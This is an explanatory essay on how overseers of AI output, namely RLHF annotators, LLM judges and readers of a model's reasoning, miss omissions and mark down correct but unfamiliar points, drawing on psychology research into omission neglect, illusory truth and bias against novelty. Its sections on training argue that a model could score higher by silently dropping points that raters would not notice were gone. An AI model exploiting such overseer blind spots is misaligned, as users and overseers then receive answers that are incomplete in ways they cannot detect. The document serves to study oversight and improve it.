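# Do human overseers penalize unfamiliar content in AI reasoning more than missing content?

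## How an overseer's judgment can go wrong by omission or by inclusion

Companies that build AI systems depend on overseers, the people (or models standing in for them) who rate, check or approve what a system produces. Their judgments shape what a model learns to write and which outputs reach users. An overseer can fail to notice that an answer leaves out a relevant consideration, or can mark down a correct one because it looks strange. If a system is penalized more for including an unusual but correct point than for omitting it, training and review will push the system to leave such points out. It is not obvious that systems are penalized this way, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

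### What overseers do

An overseer's job is often to choose between two answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of fitting language models to what people want, relies on such choices. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual sequence: annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then tune the language model to score well on those predictions. The annotators' recorded choices or scores are called preference data. Developers use this indirect method because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the core problem of the field.

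The reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *r*(*x*, *y*). In the standard version, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the scores have to satisfy

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores should each win half the time, and an answer that scores one unit higher should win about 73% of the time. A bare comparison records who won and nothing about why. An answer that lost because it skipped an important fact and an answer that lost because it contained an odd but accurate remark leave the same trace in the data.

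A second kind of overseer checks one answer against a source. Hospitals now use AI scribes to draft clinical notes from recordings of consultations, and somebody has to compare the notes with the transcripts. Expert humans are the gold standard for this work, but they are expensive and slow (*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, 2026). So the usual check is an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested such judges on clinical notes.

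Overseers may also read a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes training methods that split this reasoning into steps, score each step and feed the scores back to the model. Overseers reading a chain of thought often have no rival answer or transcript to compare it with. They can tell from the text whether the reasoning is easy to follow (its legibility), but it is much harder to tell how much of the necessary reasoning is there (its coverage).

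Any of these overseers can work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Shan and Shao calculate the reward by multiplying the answer's score on each criterion by that criterion's weight and adding the results. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal and colleagues, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labelled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. A rubric helps the overseer notice omissions, since the overseer can check the answer against each criterion. It helps less with a correct point that the rubric's author never thought of, because a point that matches no criterion adds nothing to the reward.

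### Missing, wrong and unfamiliar content

An omission is a relevant consideration or fact that the output should contain but does not. Fox and colleagues concede that a concise clinical note can properly leave things out, and deciding which absences matter is hard. When they had two frontier models grade the importance of the same clinical details, the models agreed barely more than they would have by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models with a written rubric reached 0.662 on a larger set. Ehud Reiter (2026), in *Dont ignore omissions!*, adds that unimportant detail can make a text less useful. Overseers may therefore disagree about whether a missing detail is an omission or good editing.

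A commission error is content that is wrong or unsupported. People usually call false text from a language model a hallucination. An unfamiliar inclusion is a consideration that the overseer does not know or does not expect, and it may be correct.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a persistent dry cough. A good answer might mention ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug, because they can cause one. An answer that leaves them out has an omission, while one that wrongly attributes the cough to vitamin C tablets has a commission error. To a rater who has never heard that blood pressure drugs can cause coughing, the true remark about ACE inhibitors and the false one about vitamin C look much the same, because both mention a pill that seems unrelated to the question. The rater would have to look up the claims to tell them apart, and may not do so if in a hurry.

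This distinction matters because most studies of "omission against commission" put only wrong content on the commission side. Fox and colleagues built their benchmark from pairs of notes, one clean and one flawed. In 293 of the pairs they evaluated, the flawed note had lost a fact. In the other 202, it had gained or changed one, and every addition or change was an error according to the transcript. The judges were far better at catching the additions and changes than the omissions. This is good evidence about whether judges notice missing facts, but it can't show how they treat correct but unexpected content, because the benchmark contains none.

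Language technology researchers also seem to write more about hallucination than omission. Reiter did a quick search of papers from ACL 2025, a large conference in the field, and found 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". For EMNLP 2025, another conference, the counts were 64 and 1. Keyword searches are crude, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Neither keyword would find a paper on content that is true but unfamiliar.

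In some jobs, such as translation, the distinction between omissions and additions hardly arises. Both are accuracy issues under MQM, an error scheme for professional translators, in the version held in the mailing list archive of W3C, the web standards body. A checker can assess such issues only against the source text. This is fair because a translator who inserts a true fact has still mistranslated. But an open question to a chatbot comes with no source text, so a rater who treats every unexpected addition as an error will mark answers down for including facts the rater didn't know.

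### What each mistake costs

"Penalize" runs several things together, and it helps to pull them apart. For a given flaw or apparent flaw,

expected loss = (chance the overseer notices it) × (chance the overseer then judges it a defect) × (marks the overseer deducts).

Translation checkers already separate finding an error from deciding how much to penalize it. W3C's *MQM Terminology* lists severity levels from neutral to critical, and *Preliminary Stage*, a walk-through of MQM scoring, multiplies the number of errors by a weight for their type and a penalty for their severity.

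Here is the arithmetic with some numbers. They are invented, and no study stands behind any of them.

| Case | Overseer notices | Judges it a defect | Marks deducted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A relevant point is missing | 30% | 100% | 1 | 0.30 |
| A correct but unfamiliar point is present | 90% | 40% | 1 | 0.36 |
| The same, but readers who accept the point add 0.2 marks | 90% | 40% | 1 | about 0.25 |

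In the first two rows, the unfamiliar point loses more marks than the omission, even though most readers who notice it don't object. This is because readers notice something on the page much more easily than something missing. The third row adds a bonus from readers who are pleased to learn something. They make up 54% of all readers (90% times 60%), so their bonus is worth about 0.11 marks on average. This reduces the unfamiliar point's net loss from 0.36 to about 0.25, which is less than the loss from the omission.

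Small changes in these numbers could reverse the result. A bonus of 0.11 marks instead of 0.2 would make the two losses equal. With no bonus, the unfamiliar point loses more marks only if over a third of the readers who notice it call it a defect. A more serious omission could also lose 2 marks instead of 1, which would make its expected loss 0.60 and put the two losses far apart. So the general argument that "people notice what is there" can't establish which one readers penalize more. Someone has to measure that, and the answer could well differ between a crowd worker comparing chatbot answers and a physician checking a note.

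The example compares a missing point that the overseer might have thought of with a different point that is present but unfamiliar to the overseer. In training, though, a model about to write down an unusual point must choose whether to include that same point or drop it. An overseer who has never heard of the point will almost never notice that it is gone, so dropping it loses few if any marks. If the loss is zero, the model scores higher by dropping the point even in the generous third row, unless the bonus exceeds 0.67 marks. Dropping the point can still lose marks if a rival answer, a source or a rubric shows it to the overseer.

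The middle factor is probably the least stable of the three. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research to argue that people tend to answer novel questions by forming a judgment on the spot from whatever seems relevant, and that the same person may judge differently in another context. Their argument is more about ratings of harm and values than about facts, but a rater who meets an unfamiliar consideration is in a similar position. The 40% in the table may therefore include many people who could have judged either way. Typicality bias, a preference for conventional text when quality is equal, would raise that figure.

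### Omission bias is about blame

In moral psychology, omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by action more harshly than the same harm caused by inaction. Despite its name, it is mostly unrelated to this subject.

In the classic demonstration, Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but could itself kill some children, and people were asked the highest death rate they would accept among vaccinated children. Anyone who cared only about the child's survival should accept any rate below 10 in 10,000. Most people answered well below 9. A later summary in *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that the average among these reluctant people was about 5, and that some would accept no risk at all. *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, by Ritov and Baron,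 found that reluctance grew when the vaccine's deaths would occur in a "risk group" that no available test could identify, although the overall odds were the same.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, studied judgments of character rather than decisions. In their best-known story, John is about to play Ivan Lendl in a tennis final and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In two endings, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Lendl orders the dressing himself and John says nothing. Of 57 students, 37 (65%) rated John's silence as less immoral than either recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, an eyewitness to a car accident either lies to the police or tells them nothing. Here 39 students (68%) rated saying nothing as less immoral than lying, and none rated it as more immoral.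 Among students who rated silence as less immoral in the tennis story and gave a clear account of causation, most said that John did more to cause Lendl's stomach ache when he recommended the dressing.

The effect has held up reasonably well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 people, each of whom saw only one ending per story. Participants rated acting as more immoral than not acting, by a bit under half a standard deviation. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average of 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.77. The effects were stronger for morality and blame than for decisions. The overall effect looks real, but its size is uncertain because the interval is wide and there was some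 sign of publication bias.

None of these studies tests whether people notice an omission. Spranca and colleagues presented the act and the silence side by side and told participants what John knew and what a warning would have done. Jamison and colleagues went further by requiring participants to answer five comprehension questions correctly before rating anything. In the formula above, these designs fix the first factor, the chance of noticing, at 100%.

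Baron and Ritov considered whether people give acts more weight because they pay more attention to them, and in the extreme do not evaluate omissions at all. If so, the bias should be larger when both possible outcomes are losses than when both are gains. They asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended up with the same disappointing result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. In both the gain version and the loss version, 42 of the 62 thought the investor who kept the same shares would feel better. This counts against the attention account, at least as an explanation of omission bias.

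The bias could still affect overseers in a smaller way, because a reviewer who notices a gap might deduct fewer marks for it than for a false statement. Some evidence of this leniency comes from *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025), which analyzed 369,161 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters condemned the poster in 35.1% of verdicts when the issue was concealing information and 43.2% when it was misrepresenting it. But this compares concealment with falsehood, and doesn't cover accurate remarks that a reader finds odd. The commenters also knew what had been concealed because the poster told them, whereas an AI system's answer rarely describes what it left out. An overseer therefore usually has to find the gap unaided, a task made harder by omission neglect, the tendency to judge from the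 information given without noticing what is missing.

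## Why people fail to notice missing considerations

Omission neglect is easiest to see in an experiment about cars that won't start. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein first published it in 1978 and described it again in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They gave college students a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The full tree had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief), with specific faults under each, and a seventh for "all other problems". The students imagined 100 trips delayed because a car wouldn't start and estimated how many of the failures each branch accounted for.

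One group saw the full tree, and two other groups saw trees with three branches removed. The researchers warned every group in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities", so a student who kept the missing causes in mind should have moved those causes' share into "all other problems".

| Cause | Full tree (93 students) | Starting, ignition and mischief pruned (29 students) | Battery, fuel and engine pruned (26 students) |
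|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| What "all other problems" should have been | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

The diagram shown to the group of 29 left out causes worth 39 percentage points, and the group moved only about 6 of those points to "all other problems". The group of 26 moved about 15 of 53 points there. The remaining points went to the causes still on the diagram, so the share of failures attributed to batteries rose from 26% to 43%, although nothing about batteries had changed. In a second study, people who saw a diagram with causes removed also thought that cars fail to start less often overall.

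The researchers then tested professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches. The mechanics' estimate for other problems was 6% with the full tree and 21.5% with the pruned one, when it should have reached 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a bit harsh, since the mechanics recovered about 41% of the missing share and students who saw the same pruned tree recovered 16%. Still, the mechanics missed more than half of it. They surely knew that ignition systems fail, but didn't think of it when looking at a diagram that left it out.

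Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people misjudge causes that have been pruned from a diagram: the missing causes don't come to mind, people trust whoever drew the diagram to have listed the main causes, or people are unsure which faults belong under which heading. They concluded that what comes to mind is a broad source of error in such estimates, and that unclear categories can add to it.

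### Judging a product from half a description

Most research on omission neglect comes from consumer psychology, where the missing item is usually a product feature. *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment* (Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues, 2003) starts from a puzzling result in the researchers' own 1992 study, in which people saw either a few or many of a camera's good points. Participants who knew little or a moderate amount about cameras rated the camera about equally well in both cases, and were equally confident, even though they considered the missing information important.

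To find out why people overlook missing considerations, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues had 171 undergraduates read four comments about a touring bicycle. Some read about its cornering, comfort, frame strength and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds, the experimenters took the comments away and had each student name the four to eight attributes that matter most in evaluating a bicycle. The comments were assigned at random, so if reading them had no effect, students should have named attributes from both sets about equally often. They named an average of 2.25 attributes from the set they had read and 1.23 from the other. Overall, it made little difference whether the comments praised or criticized the bicycle.

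Students seem to have used the description itself to decide what matters. Anyone who then judges the product by that standard will find the description fairly complete.

Another experiment put a number on this. Ninety-eight business students read about three good features of a car and then divided 100 percentage points of importance among its features, ignoring price. Some of them worked from a list of nine features plus "all other attributes", and gave the three features they had read about 34.7% of the weight. Others had a list of only those three plus "all other attributes", and gave them 80.8%. That left 19.2% for everything else about a car, including the six features that the longer list would have reminded them of. The students with the short list also liked the car much more, rating it 1.65 on a scale from −4 to +4, compared with 0.31 among those with the long list. (The paper prints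 these two averages in the wrong order, but the surrounding text makes the direction clear.)

The evidence on confidence is weaker. Students with the short list were slightly more confident in their ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, on cars, the correlation between overweighting the given features and confidence was just 0.05, although Sanbonmatsu and colleagues write in their discussion that the two rose together. The camera result supports the more modest claim that people's confidence often doesn't drop when they have less information.

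Omission neglect can also make judgments less favorable. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues argue that it pushes judgments further in whichever direction the available facts point, so a little criticism or praise can strongly affect how people rate a product. On this account, overseers would give an AI answer that skips a relevant consideration nearly the score that the rest of the answer deserves, so an otherwise polished and correct answer would lose very little for the omission.

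### Feeling fully informed with half the facts

Arguments are closer than product features to what an overseer has to judge. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, asked 1,261 Americans online whether a school whose water supply was drying up should merge with another school or stay separate and hope for rain. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and the three arguments for just one side.

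People who read half the arguments felt as well informed as people who read all of them. The difference on a scale of information adequacy was 0.00, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to 0.02, and the groups felt equally competent to decide. But their advice depended heavily on which arguments they had read. In the control group, which read all the arguments, 55% recommended merging. That share was about 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the case for merging and about 32 points lower among people who read only the case against. The half-informed groups were also more confident in their advice, averaging 0.71 compared with 0.65 in the control group.

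Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that their participants had no way of knowing that anything was missing. An experiment published in 1996 by Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky partly answers this. Their participants read the background to a legal dispute, then the arguments of one side or of both, and predicted how a jury would see the case. Those who read one side knew that there was another, and could have worked out much of its case from the background. They still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident than people who had read both. So even people who know that something is missing still have to work out what it is and adjust for it.

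In the school experiment, half of the half-informed participants then read the arguments they had missed. Gehlbach and colleagues expected them to keep their first opinion, and about two-thirds did. But enough people switched that the groups' overall recommendations became indistinguishable from the control group's, and average confidence fell from 0.71 to 0.67. These participants could readily use the missing arguments once they saw them. The school was fictional, so few of them can have had strong views to defend, and an expert reviewing a contested question might be more stubborn. Still, the result suggests that the expected loss from an omission is limited mainly by the chance that an overseer notices it. An overseer who does learn about a serious gap may well deduct marks for it.

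### Why an absence is hard to see

These results seem to share a mechanism. Readers can simply react to a wrong or strange sentence because it is on the page. To notice a missing consideration, they must first think of it unprompted and then check whether the text includes it.

Learning from a present feature is easier than learning from an absent one, a pattern psychologists call the feature-positive effect. Around 1970, Herbert Jenkins and Robert Sainsbury trained pigeons to tell apart two displays that were identical except for one distinctive mark. The pigeons learned well when the display with the mark led to food, but they mostly failed when the display without it led to food, although the two tasks contain the same information. Later experiments found the effect in adult humans too. These results provide little evidence about how an expert reads a chain of thought, but they suggest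 that the difficulty isn't limited to shoppers or poorly motivated students.

A person who overlooks a gap may never think of the missing attribute, or may vaguely assume that it matches the rest. *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions* (2022) describes both possibilities, and gives the example of someone who assumes that a beautiful product works well. Memory can make this kind of assumption worse. *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 1991 experiment in which people read good things about a bicycle's ride and handling but nothing about its durability. People who had to judge its durability a week later did so more favourably and more confidently than people who judged it straight away. They failed to realize that they had been told nothing about it.

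A more charitable explanation is that readers expect speakers to mention what matters, so they reasonably take silence about the warranty as a sign that it is nothing special. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues accept that this probably plays a part, but they doubt that it fully explains the result, because the most knowledgeable students read the same comments without clearly favouring the attributes in them. The instructions also allowed up to eight attributes when the description had only four, which hinted that others mattered. In any case, an overseer can't assume that the AI picked the right considerations, because the overseer's job is to check whether it did.

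In the bicycle experiment, students treated attributes as important because somebody had mentioned them. If this carries over to AI output, an overseer who meets an unfamiliar consideration might give the AI credit for raising it rather than penalize it. However, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues expect people to overweight an attribute only if they already think it is relevant or can infer that it is. It is much easier to see why frame strength matters in a bicycle than why a blood pressure drug matters to someone with a cough, so an AI that mentions the drug without explaining the link may get no such credit.

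### When people do notice

Seeing a second product can help people notice what the first description leaves out. In the experiment with the weak confidence result, 83 students read about a car with three good features, and some also read about a second car with six different good features. Students who saw only the first car named an average of 1.53 of its features as important, compared with 0.88 of the six missing ones (halved because there were twice as many). Among students who saw both cars, the numbers were 1.30 and 1.31, so the bias was gone. These students also gave the first car a lower average rating, 0.66 rather than 1.29. Sanbonmatsu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this drop could come from contrast with a car that sounded better. The second description also contained exactly the features that the first one lacked, so most other comparisons would probably help less.

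Thinking about the criteria beforehand also helps people notice what is missing, if they make the judgment soon enough afterwards. Hernandez and colleagues had students rate the importance of six features of a cable TV package. The students then decided, either immediately or a week later, whether to choose one of four packages or put off the choice to find out more. The package descriptions covered none of the features they had rated. Afterwards they divided 100 points of importance between the features in the descriptions and "all other attributes". The 63 students who decided immediately gave the unlisted attributes 20.1% of the weight, compared with 11.8% for the 51 who decided a week later. The later group also felt more confident in their decision (7.10 on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.27) and put off the choice less often (33%, compared with 52%).

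A second study, with 169 students and a buying guide to air conditioners, included a group that never saw the guide. Students who had read it a week earlier were no better at noticing the gaps than students who had never read it, and they were more confident. More than half of the students in the delayed group of the cable study, and almost half in the air conditioner study, never came back, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The benefit was modest even at its best, because students who had thought about six important features minutes earlier still gave only about a fifth of the weight to everything the descriptions left out.

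Expertise probably helps for a similar reason, since experts already have a checklist in mind. Students who knew a lot about bicycles named, on average, 2.22 of the attributes they had read about and 1.78 of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but there were only 18 of these students. The mechanics' results also suggest that expertise helps, as does *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, another study of pruned fault trees. It reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by the pruning but still did not fully adjust for it.

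Warning people that information is missing helps only sometimes. In the 1992 camera study, people moderated their ratings of a thin description only when something made them aware that important information was missing. But people given the fault tree were also warned in the instructions that the list was probably incomplete, and this barely helped. The likely difference is how specific the warning is. People who hear only that "some things may be missing" still have to think of those things themselves, which they don't have to do if the warning is that "the description doesn't cover battery life."

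Frame of mind also affects whether people notice omissions. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* (Pfeiffer, Deval and colleagues, 2014) found that people notice omissions more often when they think concretely rather than abstractly, and when they are judging something near rather than distant. A good mood may help too. In the first of four experiments in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, students in a good mood were less keen to buy a pen with an incomplete description than students in a neutral mood. That experiment had only 39 participants, which is too few to base a review process on.

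### What this means for a paid annotator

None of these experiments involved people who rate AI output. Applying the findings to paid annotators who compare chatbot answers is an inference, and parts of it could easily be wrong.

Some omissions should be easy to catch. If a user asks three questions and the chatbot answers two, the annotator can check the answer against the prompt. Considerations that the user didn't know to ask about are harder to catch, because the annotator has to recall them from memory, and they are often the reason people ask an expert. A physician who rates medical answers can often recall what is missing, but a generalist who rates answers on many subjects mostly can't do so for a tax question, and will resemble the students who knew little about bicycles.

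The criteria that helped in the experiments were set in advance and specific to the product, such as broadband speed or reliability. Annotators usually have guidelines, but a general instruction to prefer complete answers is closer to the fault tree's warning that other causes exist. If annotators read the guidelines once during training and then rate answers for weeks, the air conditioner study suggests they may be more confident than people with no training but no better at spotting gaps. The work may also encourage the distant frame of mind that Pfeiffer and colleagues found unhelpful, because annotators judge answers to other people's problems and don't have to live with the results.

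The best reason to expect annotators to notice omissions is that they see two answers side by side, but this helps only if one answer contains what the other lacks, as the second car in the experiment did by design. Two answers from the same model may well omit the same consideration. If a model mentions a consideration in 5% of its answers to a prompt, and the two answers are independent draws, an answer that omits it will be paired with one that includes it only 5% of the time. Comparison is therefore far more likely to reveal a missing consideration if the model mentions it often.

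Even when one of two answers includes a rare consideration, an annotator who mistakes it for an error will choose the other answer and never learn that the consideration was missing from it.

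## How people judge unfamiliar ideas and explanations

An annotator often can't check a correct but unfamiliar claim on the spot, so they judge it by how true it seems. That depends partly on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in information. *Make It Short and Easy*, a study of how much people trust online usernames, notes that repetition and clear presentation make information easier to process, and that people like and believe such information more. Psychologists call the extra liking that comes from repetition the mere exposure effect, and the extra belief the illusory truth effect. Typicality bias in ratings of AI text may come partly from processing fluency, since conventional phrasing is easy to process.

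### Familiar statements seem truer

*The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* used only true statements, unlike some experiments on illusory truth, which makes it a good test of how much less people believe a fact when it is new to them. Fifty-one American adults rated how interesting they found 50 obscure trivia statements, some of which appeared once and others up to nine times. A week later they rated the truth of those 50 statements and 50 new ones on a scale from 1 to 6. The average truth rating was 3.76 for new statements, 4.27 for those seen once, and 4.69 for those seen nine times. Seeing a statement once therefore produced over half of the gain from seeing it nine times.

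So people rated a true statement about half a point lower just because it was new. They still didn't reject it, since 3.76 is slightly above the middle of the scale. But the researchers chose trivia that sounded plausible, and a claim that sounds absurd would presumably start with a lower rating.

People tend to rate repeated statements as truer, an effect that is small but well established. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and found that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44), after correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects. Repetition raised ratings of false statements about as much as true ones. The effect persists even when researchers pay people to be accurate, but repetition doesn't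 reliably raise ratings of extremely implausible statements.

Fluency is the usual explanation for why familiar statements seem true. Another explanation, called referential theory, is that a statement seems true when the ideas in it are already linked in the reader's memory, as "student" and "teacher" are but "sailor" and "secretary" are not. Repetition strengthens these links. This would explain why a remark can seem wrong even when every word in it is familiar. For example, most people have heard of blood pressure drugs and of coughs but may never have connected them.

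Believing familiar things is often sensible. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* points out that people tend to seek out reliable sources, so a claim they have seen before is probably more likely to be true than a new one. A generalist annotator with two minutes per answer might do quite well by doubting whatever sounds new. This rule works badly when the AI knows more about the subject than the annotator, because many of the new claims are then correct.

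The evidence that ease of reading alone makes people believe a statement is much weaker. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements about which country a city is in, and they more often called a statement true when it appeared in a highly visible color. But in two online studies reported in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025), people read high-contrast statements faster than the others but didn't believe them more. Whether a reader has seen the content before therefore seems to matter more than how the text looks.

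### Conclusions that clash with beliefs

A claim can also seem wrong because it conflicts with something the reader already believes. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) tested this in a well-known experiment, reported in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. They gave 24 undergraduates short passages in the style of current affairs articles and asked them to assume that everything in a passage was true, then decide whether a conclusion followed logically from it. One valid argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some cigarettes are not addictive. Each student judged four arguments, one for each combination of valid or invalid logic and believable or unbelievable conclusion.

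| Share of students who accepted the argument | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

More than half of the students rejected a valid argument when its conclusion sounded false, and almost all of them accepted an invalid argument when its conclusion sounded true. An argument's validity made no difference to how often students accepted believable conclusions, but it made a difference of 38 percentage points for unbelievable ones.

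Researchers dispute whether people check an argument only when they dislike its conclusion, which would mean that strange points are examined properly and familiar ones are not examined at all. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes an analysis by Dube and colleagues in which the statistical method could explain why people seem to differ in how well they tell valid from invalid arguments when conclusions are believable or unbelievable. On that view, belief may only make people more or less likely to accept an argument, whether or not it is valid. Under both interpretations, a valid argument loses support when its conclusion is strange. The belief-bias study tested only 24 students, but *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* notes that later studies have replicated and extended its result.

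Overseers' work differs from these students' task in two ways. First, overseers usually have to judge whether an answer is right, so they should use what they know about the world. Someone who knows that cigarettes are addictive is right to mark down an answer that denies it. Second, the conclusions in the experiment contradicted what the students believed, but readers often have no belief about an unfamiliar point, so the experiment probably overstates the penalty for such points.

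### Creative ideas

People say they want creative ideas and then often turn them down. *The Bias Against Creativity* (Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo, 2010) suggests that this happens when people feel uncertain. In the first experiment, 28 people were told that they might receive extra money through a random lottery, which had made people feel uncertain in a pilot study. Another 45 were told nothing about a lottery. Everyone then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person sorts words when two categories share a key. People are scored as having a negative association with creativity if they sort faster when words like "novel" and "inventive" share a key with "vomit" and "poison" than when they share one with "sunshine" and "cake".

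The group without the lottery leaned towards creativity over practicality (a score of −0.23, where positive scores mean bias against creativity), while the uncertain group leaned towards practicality (0.15). When asked directly, the two groups expressed similar opinions of creativity.

In a second experiment, 140 students each wrote an essay arguing either that every problem has more than one correct solution or that every problem has only one. They then rated a running shoe that uses nanotechnology to adjust the thickness of its fabric and keep the foot cool. Students who had argued for a single solution rated the shoe less creative than the other students did (5.06 versus 5.76 out of 7).

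This is weaker evidence of a penalty than the paper's title suggests. Participants rated how creative the shoe was, and a person can find a shoe unoriginal and still want to buy it. Students in a pretest had also rated the shoe very practical (5.85 out of 7), so the idea was not very strange. The essay about a single correct solution may be the most relevant part, because annotators who have to pick the better of two answers are in a similar mindset. Mueller and colleagues make the same argument about gatekeepers who must identify the one "best" idea.

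*The innovation bias* provides contrary evidence, reporting an implicit preference for innovative solutions over contemporary ones. It also describes consumer research in which people favored innovative products, particularly when a bad choice wouldn't have dramatic consequences and when the product differed only moderately from what they were used to.

### Novel research

Scientific reviewing is closer to what overseers do, because a reviewer's job is to judge whether an idea is sound. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) built an experiment into a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, who didn't know who had written them. They measured each proposal's novelty by looking for pairs of subject keywords that had not appeared together in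 earlier medical literature.

More novel proposals received lower scores. On a novelty measure from 0 to 1, a proposal at 1 would score an estimated 2.67 points lower on a ten-point scale than a proposal at 0. Nearly all of this difference came from the most novel fifth of proposals. Among proposals with little novelty, slightly more novelty raised the score.

The experiment randomized who read each proposal but could not randomize how novel the proposal was. The estimate depends on controls for the topic, the author's publication record and features of the text, which were available for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations. Without any controls, the penalty falls to 0.25 points with a standard error of 0.20, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The penalty grows as Boudreau and colleagues add controls, and they take this as a sign that hidden differences between proposals don't explain it.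 Their argument is reasonable, but a penalty that appears only after adjustment deserves some caution. They also acknowledge that very novel proposals may be worse on average, in which case the reviewers were right to mark them down.

A much larger study of manuscripts submitted to scientific journals, *Is Novel Research Worth Doing* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2021), found no such penalty. It covered over 20,500 submissions to *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and nearly 7,000 to physics journals, according to *Study Finds No Publishing Bias Against Novel Research*. At the top journal, peer reviewers neither favored nor penalized novelty, and editors strongly favored it, even among manuscripts of similar quality. Novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic.

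Novelty had no strong association with later citations, which is evidence against the idea that editors were just picking papers that would do well. Wadley reports in *journal editors reviewers dont show bias against novelty* that reviewers also disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about conventional ones. This result deserves at least as much weight as the grant experiment. It covers far more decisions, and Karim Lakhani worked on both studies, so the difference in their results is unlikely to come from rival camps with different outlooks.

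The two results may be compatible. A grant proposal describes an untested idea, whereas a manuscript includes data reviewers can examine. Journals also compete to publish new findings, and authors probably don't send their weakest ideas to *Cell*. Wadley adds that the novel work journals favored was well situated in the existing literature, which fits the grant reviewers' preference for a little novelty. An AI answer that mentions an odd fact without support looks more like a proposal, while one that explains the fact and cites a source looks more like a manuscript.

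Wang and Veugelers report in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers tend to appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. Higher-impact journals may have rejected these papers, or the authors may have chosen lower-impact journals from the start. Wang and Veugelers also find that novel papers take longer to gain recognition, and that they get more citations than other papers from outside their own field but not from within it.

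### Unfamiliar content can impress people

Readers sometimes rate an explanation more highly because it includes material they don't understand. *Idea Technology and Ideology* describes several studies by Deena Weisberg and colleagues in which people found explanations of psychological findings more satisfying when they contained irrelevant neuroscience. When people compared a good explanation with a bad one, they usually picked the good one, unless only the bad one contained neuroscience. Any mention of the brain made an explanation more appealing, even without jargon.

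Weisberg and colleagues had people rate good and bad explanations, with and without added neuroscience. Experts thought the neuroscience made even the good explanations worse. Other readers rated explanations higher when they included it, especially the bad ones. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes this increase in ratings as an effect on people without advanced training.

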